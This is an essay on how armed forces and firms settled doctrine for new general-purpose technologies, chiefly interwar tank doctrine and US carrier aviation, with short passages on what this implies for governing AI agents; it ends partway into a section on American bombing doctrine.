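# How Organizations Settle on Doctrine for New General-Purpose Technology, and What That Means for AI Agents

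## What is doctrine, and what makes a technology general-purpose?

Doctrine is an organization's shared, taught account of how it will use its people and equipment. The word comes from the Latin *doctrina*, meaning teaching, and for centuries it was used mainly in religion. Armed forces now use it for the principles, methods and vocabulary they teach their members before a fight. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and needs changes in other technologies and in organization to deliver its benefits. Electricity is the standard example. An organization usually acquires such a technology before anyone knows how best to use it, so somebody has to decide what it is for, who commands it and what it may not do.

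Armed forces settled on doctrine for tanks, aircraft, submarines and nuclear weapons, and both they and factories did so for electricity. Armed forces and companies are now doing the same for AI agents. These are AI models that are given tools, memory and a goal, and that take a series of actions with limited human direction. How did organizations make these decisions in the past, and which explanations of their choices does the evidence support? When did safety rules become a fixed part of practice, when did they disappear, and how much of that applies to AI agents?

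### Doctrine and its neighbours

The aircraft carrier shows how doctrine differs from equipment. The British navy had the equipment in 1917, in HMS *Furious*, but working out how to use aeroplanes launched from a ship took much of the next two decades. The same ship could serve as a lookout for the battleship's guns, as some saw it, or as a floating airfield. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* recounts how field experiments, war games and pressure from naval aviators led the US Navy to the second view.

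Strategy concerns the ends a state pursues and the broad means it commits to them. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy helped shift the army towards preparing for large battles against opponents of similar strength, but it did not specify how a brigade should fight one. Policy covers what an institution permits or requires. A 2012 US Defense Department directive required that autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention) allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That requirement does not cover how to fight with such a weapon.

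Law binds an organization from outside, and it can assign work differently than doctrine does. For example, US law makes helping friendly governments defend themselves against insurgents a core mission of special operations forces, while doctrine obliges every service to have forces trained and ready for it (Small Wars Journal, *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence*, 2008). The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) wrote that doctrine shared between the services is "neither policy nor strategy", but makes both effective when the country uses force.

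The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is a reference for commanders on using AI across the service's missions. According to CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025), the note draws on joint policy, public law, academic research and expert advice. It is meant to supplement the Defense Department's AI strategies, and it also identifies gaps in existing guidance. Doctrine usually records what an armed force already knows to work, so these gaps suggest that the service is still at an early stage in its use of AI.

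### From the manual to the habit

The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines the army's doctrine as fundamental principles for conducting operations, with the tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols that support them. Doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". Most of it is descriptive, meaning that a commander may adapt it to circumstances. A smaller part is prescriptive. For example, a soldier who calls for a medical evacuation sends the same nine lines in the same order every time. Prescriptive doctrine also covers the law of war, the control measures that keep units from firing on each other, and terms and reports that have to mean the same thing to everyone.

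A safety norm is a written or customary limit on the use of a technology, meant to prevent accidents, unlawful harm or loss of control. If doctrine writers frame the limit as a procedure, soldiers must follow it, but if they frame it as a technique, soldiers can treat it as advice.

Doctrine exists at several levels, and the manual is one of them. Schools and exercises turn the text into training. The organization chart determines who owns the equipment, whose officers win promotion by using it and whose permission a user needs. Habit, the lowest level, is what people do on an ordinary day without looking anything up. The primer records a casual definition of doctrine, "what 51 percent of the force does", that actually defines habit.

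Habit can differ from the manual because changes take time to spread. The U.S. Army estimates that the force often needs one to three years to fully understand a major change, and that the change may take up to five years to spread throughout it. The Army's main operations manual went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, about one every five years, so a slow unit may finish absorbing one edition just as the next appears. The longest gap, from 1923 to 1939, covers most of the years in which armies were working out how to use tanks. The manual also lags behind habit when units in the field find something that works, other units copy it, and doctrine writers take it up later.

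Belief is the harder obstacle. The first page of the US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 counterinsurgency manual includes the sentence "Soldiers and Marines are expected to be nation-builders as well as warriors", quoted in World Politics Review's *Counterinsurgency*. Publishing such a statement does not ensure that soldiers act on it. Austin Long's *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence*, published by RAND, compared American counterinsurgency doctrine and operations in the 1960s with those of 2003 to 2006. It tested and rejected the assumption that written doctrine and operations are tightly linked, finding that ingrained beliefs about what the organization does had much more influence. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, repeats a remark from Vietnam that illustrates such beliefs. It is widely ascribed to an anonymous senior officer, who would not see the army's institutions and traditions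 "destroyed just to win this lousy war".

Long's evidence comes only from the United States, and from a kind of war that many of its officers considered a distraction from the big war in Europe, so the gap between written doctrine and what officers did was probably wider there than usual. But the British army had the problem too. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Army doctrine primer*, since withdrawn, was part of an effort to change the army's "cultural attitude to doctrine", which would have been unnecessary if officers already followed the manual.

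Companies have doctrine too, though they seldom call it that. Some of it is written down as operating procedures, but much of it is set by access rights, which determine what an account can open, change or spend, and default settings, which determine what the software does when nobody chooses otherwise. Suppose a firm's written procedure requires an engineer to review every change to its website before publication. If any account can publish directly, and the publishing tool skips review unless someone switches it on, changes are likely to go out unreviewed when people are busy. Access rights can be stronger than anything in an army manual, because a person can ignore a rule but cannot easily use a permission that the account lacks. Defaults are easier to change, but few people change them, and the software's supplier often picked them, so a firm can end up with a doctrine that nobody in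 it decided on.

### Does "innovation" have to mean improvement?

Scholars call a major change in an armed force's doctrine and organization a military innovation. They disagree about whether the change has to be an improvement. Adam Grissom reviewed the field in 2006 and found that most of it relied on an unstated definition, "a change in operational praxis that produces a significant increase in military effectiveness" (quoted in Kuo 2021, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*). Under that definition, a change that fails doesn't count as an innovation.

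Counting only successes as innovation biases the evidence, because a researcher who collects cases of innovation will then find that the forces involved fared well. The political scientist Stephen Rosen looked for clearly mistaken innovations in the US armed forces for a 1991 book that became a standard work, and reported finding none. Kendrick Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, argues that innovation can be harmful, and draws two of its three historical comparisons from those same forces. Kuo defines harmful innovation as a major change in how a force fights that leaves it less effective. This can happen because a service that innovates destroys old ways of fighting as it creates new ones, and may destroy more than it creates.

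Definitions based on intent fall between these positions. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, in a 2022 article that Inkstick summarizes, use the definition of changes in warfare "designed to increase the ability of a military community to generate power". CNA, an American defence research organization, has a similarly hedged definition, a significant change "potentially resulting in greater military effectiveness". Norway is one awkward case for definitions based on intent, because its new joint doctrine served purposes that had little to do with fighting better, according to work by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland that Griffin cites.

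Defining innovation by intent is nonetheless better for studying decisions as people made them. An officer in 1930 could know that an army was reorganizing around the tank, but not whether the reorganization would work. A definition that depends on the result is useless to that officer and to someone watching an armed force adopt AI agents today. It also obscures refusals to innovate that turned out to be correct, which Griffin notes scholars rarely study.

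### Three tests for a general-purpose technology

Economists and economic historians largely agree on three criteria for a general-purpose technology, which *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies to military affairs. The technology must have great scope for continual improvement. It must be pervasive, with varied uses across many sectors. It must also have strong complementarities with other technologies, so that its full benefit comes only after those have changed too.

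Electricity meets all of these criteria. Engineers kept improving electrical systems for decades after the dynamo (1866) and the transformer (1886), and used them in lighting, communications, transport and machinery. The complementarity is clearest in factories, where the gains from electric power depended on advances in machine tools that let each machine run from its own motor. Armed forces found a similarly wide range of uses.

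A technology can transform warfare without being general-purpose. Aircraft engines improved continually and had strong complementarities with other technologies, so they pass two of the tests, but they fail on breadth because they do a narrow range of jobs. Ding and Dafoe offer a rough check from ordinary language, which has the words "electrification" and "computerization" but no equivalent for the aircraft engine. Submarines also fail on breadth and, in Ding and Dafoe's view, on room for continual improvement.

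Ding and Dafoe claim only that AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity. AI seems to meet the first two criteria, since the models keep improving and the same underlying methods are used for translation, logistics, programming and image analysis. Whether it meets the third is partly a forecast, because that criterion concerns benefits that arrive after organizations have rearranged their data, software and jobs.

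Theories of military innovation are hard to apply to AI as a whole because they rest mostly on narrow technologies, such as carriers and nuclear weapons, which AI does not resemble. They may fit a particular use of AI better. An agent that plans air strikes is one application with one set of users, so the disputes over who should command the tank may be a fair guide to disputes over the agent. The adoption of AI across the military is closer to that of electricity, because hundreds of such applications appear in different branches and nobody decides about all of them at once.

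### Equipment or subordinate?

Armies write about equipment and people in separate books. The U.S. Army puts the details of its equipment in technical manuals, while doctrine guides how soldiers perform their tasks. Officers disagreed bitterly over the tank's purpose, but it was clearly equipment, because a crew drove, aimed and fired it, and the crew received the orders.

Someone can give an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, uses its tools and reacts to what it finds. This looks much like what the US Army calls mission command, in which commanders issue orders without detailed instructions and expect subordinates to use their initiative. Mission command works because both sides have learned the same doctrine, so the commander can leave out most of the details. A commander has to find out, preferably in an exercise, whether an agent will fill in those details as a trained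 officer would.

There is a reasonable case for calling an AI agent equipment. It cannot face a court martial, and people remain responsible for what it does. Calling it a subordinate may let those people shift the blame to it. Organizations also have good routines for equipment, such as testing before use and recall after a failure, and these suit software well. But testers can try only the situations they think of, and an agent with a broad goal will meet others. That calls for the methods organizations apply to staff: limited authority, supervision, and a rule about when to stop and ask. Companies face this choice when they decide whether an agent should work under an employee's login or have its own account.

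### How early choices set

The formative period runs from an organization's first use of a technology until its doctrine for that technology is stable. For the aircraft carrier, it began in 1917 and ran into the Second World War, because it became clear only in combat how much the reach of ship-launched aircraft mattered against the battleship's guns. The end of the period is harder to date for a general-purpose technology because the technology keeps improving, and doctrine writers may finish a manual for a version that people have stopped using.

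Lock-in is when an organization keeps an early choice because changing it has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. An army that has fought one way for twenty years may be locked in, or it may have found something that works. To tell the difference from outside, one needs evidence about what a change would have required and whether the alternative was really better. The U.S. Army warns in its primer that hastily adopting unproven ideas can end in failed operations, and that failing to adopt proven ones can lock the army into ineffective practices.

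Safety norms go through the same process. A limit built into training, permissions and the organization chart during the formative period may survive later pressure to drop it, because dropping it would mean reorganizing. For the same reason, a limit left out early is hard to add later. If a company gives an agent broad access to its systems and builds a year of work around that access, it will have to rebuild much of that work to revoke the access.

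## Why did armies with similar tanks build such different forces between the wars?

Between the wars, Britain, Germany, France and the United States worked out how to use tanks from much the same evidence, but by 1940 they had built very different forces. All four armies had used tanks or fought against them by November 1918. They knew that a tank could cross a trench under machine-gun fire, that a field gun could destroy it, and that it was likely to break down.

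Historians have found that Britain's tank visionaries got much of what they asked for. In the popular explanation, by contrast, a few far-sighted officers saw what the tank could do, but a reactionary majority stood in their way. *The Armored Force Command*, a US Army history, opens with this story, setting "a few forward looking men" against the inertia of everyone else. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart supplied the British version, in which Germany listened to its visionaries and won, while Britain ignored its own and lost. Kuo notes that this version was dominant until the 1980s.

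### Britain bets on the tank alone

Britain ended the First World War with the best tanks and the most advanced ideas about them. It also gave tanks their own branch, the Royal Tank Corps. Liddell Hart and Colonel J. F. C. Fuller developed most of the theory, and three officers of the corps, George Lindsay, Charles Broad and Percy Hobart, put it into practice. They expected a fast force made up almost entirely of tanks to defeat the enemy's tanks, then drive into the rear and paralyse the headquarters there. Infantry and artillery would play little part in the battle and would occupy the ground afterwards.

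This broke with the combined-arms approach the British army had learned by 1918, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and other branches fought in one formation so that each covered the others' weaknesses. But combined arms needed a lot of men, and the army had shrunk from 3.5 million to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice, while the empire it policed had grown. Fuller reckoned that one division of the new type would be worth at least four of the old in a major war. That was an attractive claim for a general with too many commitments and a falling budget.

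The army tested the idea in 1927 with the Experimental Mechanized Force, the world's first fully mechanized brigade. It combined a battalion of light tanks and similar vehicles for scouting, a battalion of medium tanks for the assault, a machine-gun battalion, five artillery batteries and a company of engineers. Some vehicles ran on wheels and others on tracks, so the force could move together only very slowly.

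The mechanized force ended each of its two training seasons with a large exercise against a more traditional opponent. In 1927 it had to take some high ground, but the opposing infantry division marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same division, now with a tank company, armoured cars and extra artillery, fought the mechanized force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

These results were weak evidence for any conclusion. Major General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, admitted that he had designed those of 1928 to expose the force's limitations. Liddell Hart nonetheless concluded that armoured and unarmoured vehicles did not work well together, and that the unarmoured ones should be removed. An obvious alternative was to give the infantry and gunners vehicles that could keep up, but this would have been expensive. Money was so short that a single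 experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's annual budget for tank experiments.

Critics raised the right objection at the time. In a 1927 army training memorandum, they complained that tanks were assaulting positions without covering fire to suppress the anti-tank guns, contrary to the principles of the First World War. Liddell Hart replied that the umpires overrated those guns. Coloured flags represented them on exercise, and flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas real guns cost money. General Sir George Milne, the army's professional head, sided with the enthusiasts. In September 1927, before the second season, he told the force that "we are working on absolutely the right lines".

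Broad then set out the doctrine in a 1929 pamphlet, *Mechanized and Armoured Formations*, which described brigades made up only of tanks, with light tanks scouting and medium tanks attacking. A 1931 revision allowed for artillery support in attacks on prepared positions, but treated such attacks as rare. In 1933 Milne's successor, Field Marshal Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, made an all-tank brigade permanent, though popular accounts usually describe him as a leading reactionary.

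A further trial in 1934 could have changed the design. Lindsay, who had come to favour a mixed division, commanded a force that combined Hobart's tank brigade with an infantry brigade and mechanized artillery. It had three days to break into the enemy's rear and destroy supply and command centres. The opposing infantry division blocked its retreat with mines, anti-tank guns and a few motorized units, and defeated it. The units had barely trained together, Lindsay and Hobart did not get on, and the umpires' restrictions made the task harder. But the Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, and Hobart's preference for an independent tank brigade prevailed.

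Historians disagree about when British doctrine went wrong. Kuo dates the error to the late 1920s. Searle (2023) argues in *The Great Doctrine Disaster* that British doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935. Searle blames the suppression of the manual *Tank Training* that year, the replacement of coordinated manuals with scattered pamphlets, and the decision to mechanize the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. In separate work on the cavalry, Searle argues that this last decision delayed a balanced armoured force and left the army with too many weak light tanks when war began.

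Searle's account puts some of the blame back on the army's leadership, but the two explanations are compatible. The all-tank brigade already existed by 1933, and once nobody was coordinating the manuals, little made tank officers, infantry and gunners reconcile their plans. The Mobile Division the army authorized in 1937 had two mechanized cavalry brigades (mostly in light tanks), a tank brigade and two infantry battalions. The last pre-war version had one infantry battalion, but during the war the army settled on four.

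### Germany keeps its infantry and guns

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men, so the Germans began with studies and written doctrine. *Two Lectures* (Murray, 2002) describes how General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. They had to report what new situations had arisen, how well pre-war ideas had worked in them, and which problems remained unsolved. A 1921 regulation on combined arms drew on the methods of 1918 and included tanks in support of infantry, although the army had none.

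Its successor was *Truppenführung* ("command of troops"), which the army issued in two parts in 1933 and 1934. *Truppenführung* said that tanks and infantry attacking together should have the same objective, preferably the enemy's artillery. But it warned that tanks tied closely to the infantry's pace would lose the advantage of speed and become easy targets. It treated tanks as one part of a battle that every branch fought together, and officers of every branch learned from it.

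German officers had radical ideas too. Seeckt wanted a small professional army that would strike before the enemy could mobilize, but the army dropped the plan after the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 showed how optimistic its assumptions were. Others proposed a guerrilla war against invaders. The army gave up that idea after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, while the British were explaining away their own disappointing exercises in the same years.

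The German army began practical work with vehicles early and on a small scale. After a motor-transport exercise in the Harz mountains in 1922, Seeckt praised the idea but wrote that much about the tactical use of vehicles remained unclear, and he ordered every staff to study the report. Later the army trained with dummy tanks, and with a few real ones at a secret school in the Soviet Union. By 1929 Heinz Guderian, the best-known German advocate of tanks, had concluded that they would be of little use unless the other branches could move with them. In 1931 he commanded a motor-transport battalion that practised with mock tanks, armoured cars, motorcycles and anti-tank guns together.

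In 1935 the German army formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions, within a new branch for mobile troops. On paper each had 561 tanks, too many for its infantry to support, which was a milder version of the British mistake. But the divisions had their own motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, and their staffs trained to command mixed groups. If enemy tanks appeared, the German tanks were supposed to fall back and draw them towards a hidden line of anti-tank guns. Guderian also insisted on a radio in every tank.

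Successive chiefs of the German general staff supported mechanization, so Guderian was not its only advocate. Other branches competed for the vehicles, and the army gave some tanks to the infantry and to cavalry-style "light divisions", but 24 of its 33 tank battalions were in panzer divisions by September 1939. The rest of the army walked and relied on horses and railways, contrary to the popular image of a fast, fully mechanized force. In Poland that month, most commanders distributed the panzer divisions among their armies and used them to lead a conventional advance.

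### France and the United States leave tanks to the infantry

France had its own visionary, General Jean-Baptiste Estienne, who had led its tanks in the war. In 1920 he proposed an armoured army of 100,000 men and 4,000 tanks, with infantry and artillery in tracked vehicles. His plan was closer to the successful armoured forces of the 1940s than anything Fuller wrote, but the French army put tanks under the infantry.

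Historians call the French doctrine methodical battle. Commanders planned an attack centrally and in stages. The infantry advanced under artillery fire to a set line, then waited while the guns moved up for the next stage. Tanks supported the infantry at walking pace. The approach suited an army of conscripts who, from 1928, served only a year, and a country that could not bear losses like those of 1916. It coped badly with surprise, because headquarters that had planned everything in advance could not quickly change the plan. A new manual in 1936 took account of tanks operating independently but kept the timetable. It also restricted radio use, for fear that the enemy would listen in.

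The French cavalry developed its own approach, spending the 1920s trying out teams of armoured cars, half-tracks, light tanks and artillery. In 1934 the army formed a "light mechanized division" that looked much like a panzer division, but its task was to scout and screen, not to break through.

In the same year, Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a book that called for a professional armoured army of 100,000. French politicians distrusted professional soldiers and aggressive plans, so the book nearly wrecked the quieter modernization already under way. France formed its first heavy armoured divisions only after the war had begun and issued its regulation for large armoured units in March 1940, weeks before the German attack.

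In the United States, Congress abolished the wartime tank corps and gave tanks to the infantry in the National Defense Act of 1920. According to *Modern Weapons and Traditional Tactics*, the infantry decided almost at once how to use them. By 1922, its doctrine was for heavy tanks to go a few hundred yards ahead to clear wire and machine guns, while light tanks fought beside the riflemen. This changed little before 1940. O'Donnell (2025), in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization*, writes that Americans reached no consensus on whether tanks should support infantry or manoeuvre independently, which may be true of the army as a whole.

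The infantry could not agree on which tank to buy. The War Department wanted a medium tank of no more than 15 tons, to suit the limits of bridges and railway cars, but the prototypes weighed 23 tons or more. One chief of infantry insisted on a light tank with its engine at the front, and stopped the branch's tank expert from objecting. Testers later found that the engine overheated the crew and blocked the driver's view. O'Donnell counts 51 light and 38 medium variants between 1923 and 1943.

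In the early 1930s the infantry asked for 24 tanks to begin studying tactics. The War Department refused, so the infantry asked for five. Edward Croft, who became chief of infantry in 1933, complained of "entirely too much talk on, and too little getting of, tanks". The first 18 of a new light model reached the Infantry School in March 1936. By then the army had kept the same doctrine for 14 years without enough modern tanks to test it.

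*Modern Weapons and Traditional Tactics* blames lack of money more than conservatism. Lack of money does explain why the doctrine went untested, but it explains less of the doctrine's content, since the Germans had even fewer tanks in the 1920s and reached a different view. Which branch controlled the tanks seems to have mattered more. Infantry officers read about massed tank attacks in their own journal and paid little attention, and they objected when the army set up a separate mechanized force in 1930. Douglas MacArthur, the chief of staff, disbanded it the next year and told the infantry and cavalry each to mechanize. Since the law reserved tanks for the infantry, the cavalry bought "combat cars", which were light tanks under another name. The army did not create an Armored Force outside both branches until 1940, after the fall of France.

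### Tank numbers in May 1940

Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks. France had more than 3,000 facing them, and the British had a few hundred. Only about a quarter of the German tanks were the newer Mark III and Mark IV. Most of the others were Mark Is, which were training vehicles with two machine guns, or Mark IIs, which had a 20-millimetre cannon and thin armour. The best French tank, the B1 bis, had 60 millimetres of frontal armour, a 75-millimetre gun in its hull and a 47-millimetre gun in its turret.

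Some differences in equipment favoured Germany, but they came from doctrine. In the French B1 bis, one man had to command the tank and also aim and fire the turret gun, which was tolerable in a slow attack that someone else had planned. The German Mark III and IV had three-man turrets, so the commander could concentrate on commanding. Many French tanks had no radio, or had one meant for talking to nearby infantry. France also gave a large share of its tanks to battalions that supported infantry. By 1940 Germany had put its tanks into ten panzer divisions, and it sent seven of them through the Ardennes.

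The campaign is a poor test of tank doctrine alone, because the German plan exploited Allied expectations so well. The best French and British mobile units had hurried into Belgium, and the panzer divisions cut in behind them. But the figures rule out more or better-armoured tanks as the reason Germany won.

### The desert test

North Africa offers a better comparison of the British and German designs than France, where British tanks played only a small and late part. In the desert, they fought the Germans for nearly two years on open ground, where tank enthusiasts had always wanted to fight. Hobart had trained the armoured division in Egypt before the war. The British began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery, and their tanks were roughly as good, but the Germans had better anti-tank guns.

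On 18 November 1941, the British Eighth Army launched Operation Crusader to relieve Tobruk, a port that German and Italian forces under General Erwin Rommel had besieged since April. The army planned to send its armoured brigades across the frontier to find the panzer divisions and destroy them in a tank battle. The infantry divisions expected tanks to protect them against enemy tanks, and refused to move far until that battle was under way.

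Rommel did not come out to fight on the first day, and the three main British armoured brigades separated. One went north towards the airfield at Sidi Rezegh, near Tobruk. One stayed back to guard the infantry's flank. The third, the 22nd Armoured Brigade, went west to Bir el Gubi, where the Italian Ariete armoured division had dug in its guns. On 19 November the brigade charged them with very little artillery and almost no infantry. Its tanks overran some forward positions. By some accounts, Italian soldiers surrendered, then went back to their guns when they saw that no British infantry was coming to take them prisoner. The brigade lost about 40 of its roughly 150 tanks.

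Over the next few days the panzer divisions concentrated at Sidi Rezegh and fought the British brigades separately. They moved anti-tank guns forward with their tanks, and British tanks that charged or tried to go round the flank ran into the guns. The standard response was for infantry to locate the guns and artillery to suppress them. Eighth Army had far more field artillery than Rommel, but most of it was elsewhere with the infantry, so the Germans usually had more guns where the tanks fought. Within a week most of the British cruiser tanks, the fast type the armoured brigades used, had been lost or broken down.

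The Germans suffered in the same way when they abandoned their own methods. On 23 November they drove tanks and infantry in trucks straight at a South African brigade. They destroyed the brigade but lost around 70 of some 160 tanks, many of them to its artillery. Eighth Army eventually relieved Tobruk because it had more reserves, and because its infantry, closely supported by slow, heavily armoured tanks, fought through to the garrison.

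British commanders drew this lesson themselves. William Gott, who led the 7th Armoured Division in the battle, wrote that the Germans coordinated tanks, anti-tank guns, artillery and infantry in every phase. German officers criticized the British on the same point, which makes it less likely that British generals were blaming doctrine to excuse their own decisions.

The British took another year to unlearn the doctrine. At Gazala in May and June 1942 their armour again fought without its infantry, and Eighth Army lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt. It began to recover at El Alamein in July, when infantry and concentrated artillery stopped Rommel's advance. At Alam Halfa, from the end of August, British tanks and anti-tank guns held their fire in hidden positions until the panzers were within 300 yards, and more than 100 field guns then joined in. General Bernard Montgomery, who had taken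 command in August, spent the weeks after the battle rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together. The October attack opened with a bombardment of the enemy's guns, and infantry then advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire, as in 1918. The army suffered 13,110 casualties, close to the 13,000 Montgomery had told the medical services to expect.

Kuo attributes much of this recovery to the return of combined arms. Rommel's supply lines also grew longer in 1942, and the British received American tanks and a much better anti-tank gun. Those advantages surely helped, but the British had already lost at Gazala with more tanks than Rommel, including the first American Grants, which had 75-millimetre guns.

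## How did navies and air forces write air doctrine before a war could test it?

Navies and air forces faced a harder problem with aircraft than armies did with tanks. By 1918 tanks had fought in many battles, but no aircraft carrier had ever fought another, and nobody had tried to defeat an industrial country by bombing its factories. Officers had to work out doctrine for carriers and bombers from theory, games and exercises. The US Navy's ideas about carriers proved fairly sound when war came. But the British and Americans were wrong to believe that bombers could reach their targets without fighter escort, and thousands of airmen died before commanders abandoned that belief.

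### From the game floor to the flight deck

The US Navy developed its carrier doctrine at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, at the Bureau of Aeronautics in Washington, and in the fleet. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) traces how each passed its results to the others through the 1920s.

The U.S. Navy began developing its air doctrine with war games. Admiral William Sims, who became president of the Naval War College after the First World War, had officers fight imaginary battles in which one team played the enemy. The staff regularly asked aviators, and later the Bureau of Aeronautics, for figures on real aircraft and built them into the rules. Harris Lanning, who ran the tactics department, let students use aircraft almost as they liked, provided the planes did only what aviators said real planes could do.

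In a war game at the end of 1923, the American side had five carriers and its opponent four. The real navy had one, the small and still experimental *Langley*. The American players launched 200 aircraft at the enemy fleet and damaged its carriers and a battleship. From games like this, officers learned that carriers fight differently from battleships. A battleship fires a steady stream of shells and can shift to a new target when one sinks. A carrier's aircraft attack together and then return to rearm, so its power comes in pulses. According to Murray, twice as many aircraft in a pulse do about twice the damage. A carrier captain should therefore launch as many planes as possible, do so before the enemy does, and target the enemy's carriers first.

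Captain Joseph Reeves, who had studied at Newport and then led its tactics department, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925. He was surprised to find that the *Langley* had never had more than six planes in the air at once. *Midway* (Wildenberg, 2005) attributes this to the British practice, which the crew had copied, of landing each plane on a clear deck. Handlers had to stop the plane, push it to the lift and lower it to the hangar before the next one could land. Under Reeves, the crew began parking planes at the front of the deck, behind a crash barrier that protected them from any plane that failed to stop. Handlers formed specialized teams and wore coloured jerseys that showed their jobs.

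The *Langley* could keep 16 planes in the air by February 1926 and 22 a year later. In April 1928 it sailed for Hawaii with 42 on board. Murray gives a faster rise, from 14 to 48 within a year, but Wildenberg's figures, used here, are more detailed and include dates. The barrier and the jerseys improved safety and saved time. They probably lasted because a ship could not operate so many planes without them, so dropping them would not have made operations faster.

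The Bureau of Aeronautics turned such findings into equipment. Admiral William Moffett ran it from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to see an idea go from a war game to a finished ship. The bureau controlled its own funds, so it could keep paying for engine starters, arresting gear and better engines without defending each one in the yearly budget. Moffett accepted that pilots would wreck many planes in training. He also had allies in Congress, which gave flyers a reason to stay in the navy by requiring carrier captains to be aviators.

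The fleet then tried the ideas at sea in 21 large annual exercises, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. Planners took questions from the Newport games, and the umpires were often Newport instructors who carried the results back. According to The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020), the navy let one vessel stand for several to make up for ships it lacked, and the *Langley* often represented a much larger carrier.

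The first big carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, joined the exercises in January 1929. *Saratoga* left the battle fleet, launched 83 planes against the Panama Canal and surprised the defenders. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* calls this exercise the first test of an independent carrier force, and notes that it also exposed how vulnerable such a force was. Over the next few years the two carriers fought mock duels, and the one that struck first won repeatedly. The bureau responded with a new type of aircraft, the scout bomber, which could find an enemy carrier and immediately attack its flight deck. One model, the Douglas SBD, did most of the damage at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

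### How much the games settled

Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that war gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the navy's change from battleships to carriers. The games reached people whom aviators could not easily have persuaded. According to a Hoover Institution essay, both sides in the games had plenty of aircraft, so officers who had never flown learned what planes could do. One was Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers at Midway.

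*Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) argues that the navy was much less ready than this suggests. Official reports on the Panama raid, and on a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, focused more on operational shortcomings than on what the raids implied for strategy. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, himself an aviator, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Such caution had a technical basis at least in the 1920s, when carrier planes could not lift a bomb that would sink a battleship, and a torpedo attack meant flying low and slowly towards anti-aircraft guns.

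The biggest gap was in how to use several carriers together. In the battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942, American carriers fought alone or in loose pairs, improvised their communications, and could not reliably direct their fighters. After one of these battles, the captain of the *Enterprise* wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". The Pacific Fleet issued one in mid-1943, and its carriers had mastered it by early 1944. By then they had better radios and radar, and commanders had partly replaced the pulse with a continuous flow of aircraft over the target.

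Treaties and tight budgets had left the navy with too few carriers to practise this before the war. Newport could have studied the problem in games, which need no real ships, but van Tol found no record that it worked on the problem in the 1930s. That is odd because Reeves commanded the whole US fleet for part of that time. The navy's doctrine was therefore soundest on the questions that had been through the loop, such as deck handling and striking first, and weakest on this one, which had not. This pattern is better evidence for the method than the victory at Midway, where luck played a large part.

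### Carriers in Britain and Japan

Britain had invented the aircraft carrier and led the world in carrier aviation in 1918. That year the new Royal Air Force (RAF) took over the navy's aircraft, and it kept control until 1939. Officers who had flown from ships moved to the RAF, where they advanced by favoring bombers. The navy had to ask an often hostile Air Ministry for planes. The RAF opposed larger carrier air groups because each naval aircraft left less money for the RAF's own planes.

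British crews had so few aircraft that they had little reason to speed up deck operations, and the navy could not afford to replace its early carriers. Van Tol concludes that the navy was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". Its officers valued aircraft mainly for finding the enemy fleet and correcting the battleships' fire, and they were too sure of this plan to question it much. They could still improvise, as in November 1940, when 21 old-fashioned biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* crippled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto.

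Japan's navy kept control of its own aircraft but made a mistake in designing its first large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. It gave them several stacked flight decks, probably on British advice, and had to rebuild both ships in the mid-1930s. Wildenberg argues that this took time Japan could have spent on deck handling. Japanese crews never adopted the deck park, so on the eve of war a typical Japanese carrier had 63 aircraft and an American one 72. Japanese carriers also had no scouting squadrons and relied on a few floatplanes from cruisers.

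Japan was ahead in massing carriers. Its officers learned from the war in China that they needed many planes in the air together, and in April 1941 they combined their carriers in the First Air Fleet. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, writes that the Americans imitated Japanese fleet-carrier warfare. They may have imitated the massing, but they developed their deck methods and their focus on enemy carriers themselves. Japanese airmen gained combat experience in China, but China had no carriers, so they got no practice at finding one. At Midway their floatplanes found the American carriers too late for Japan to strike first.

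### The bomber that needed no escort

American bombing doctrine came from the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained officers of the army's air arm. Its instructors thought of a modern economy as an "industrial web", in which the loss of a few vital factories would stop many others. Bombers would fly in daylight to aim accurately and high enough to be hard to hit. They would fly in close formation so that each bomber's machine guns helped protect the others.

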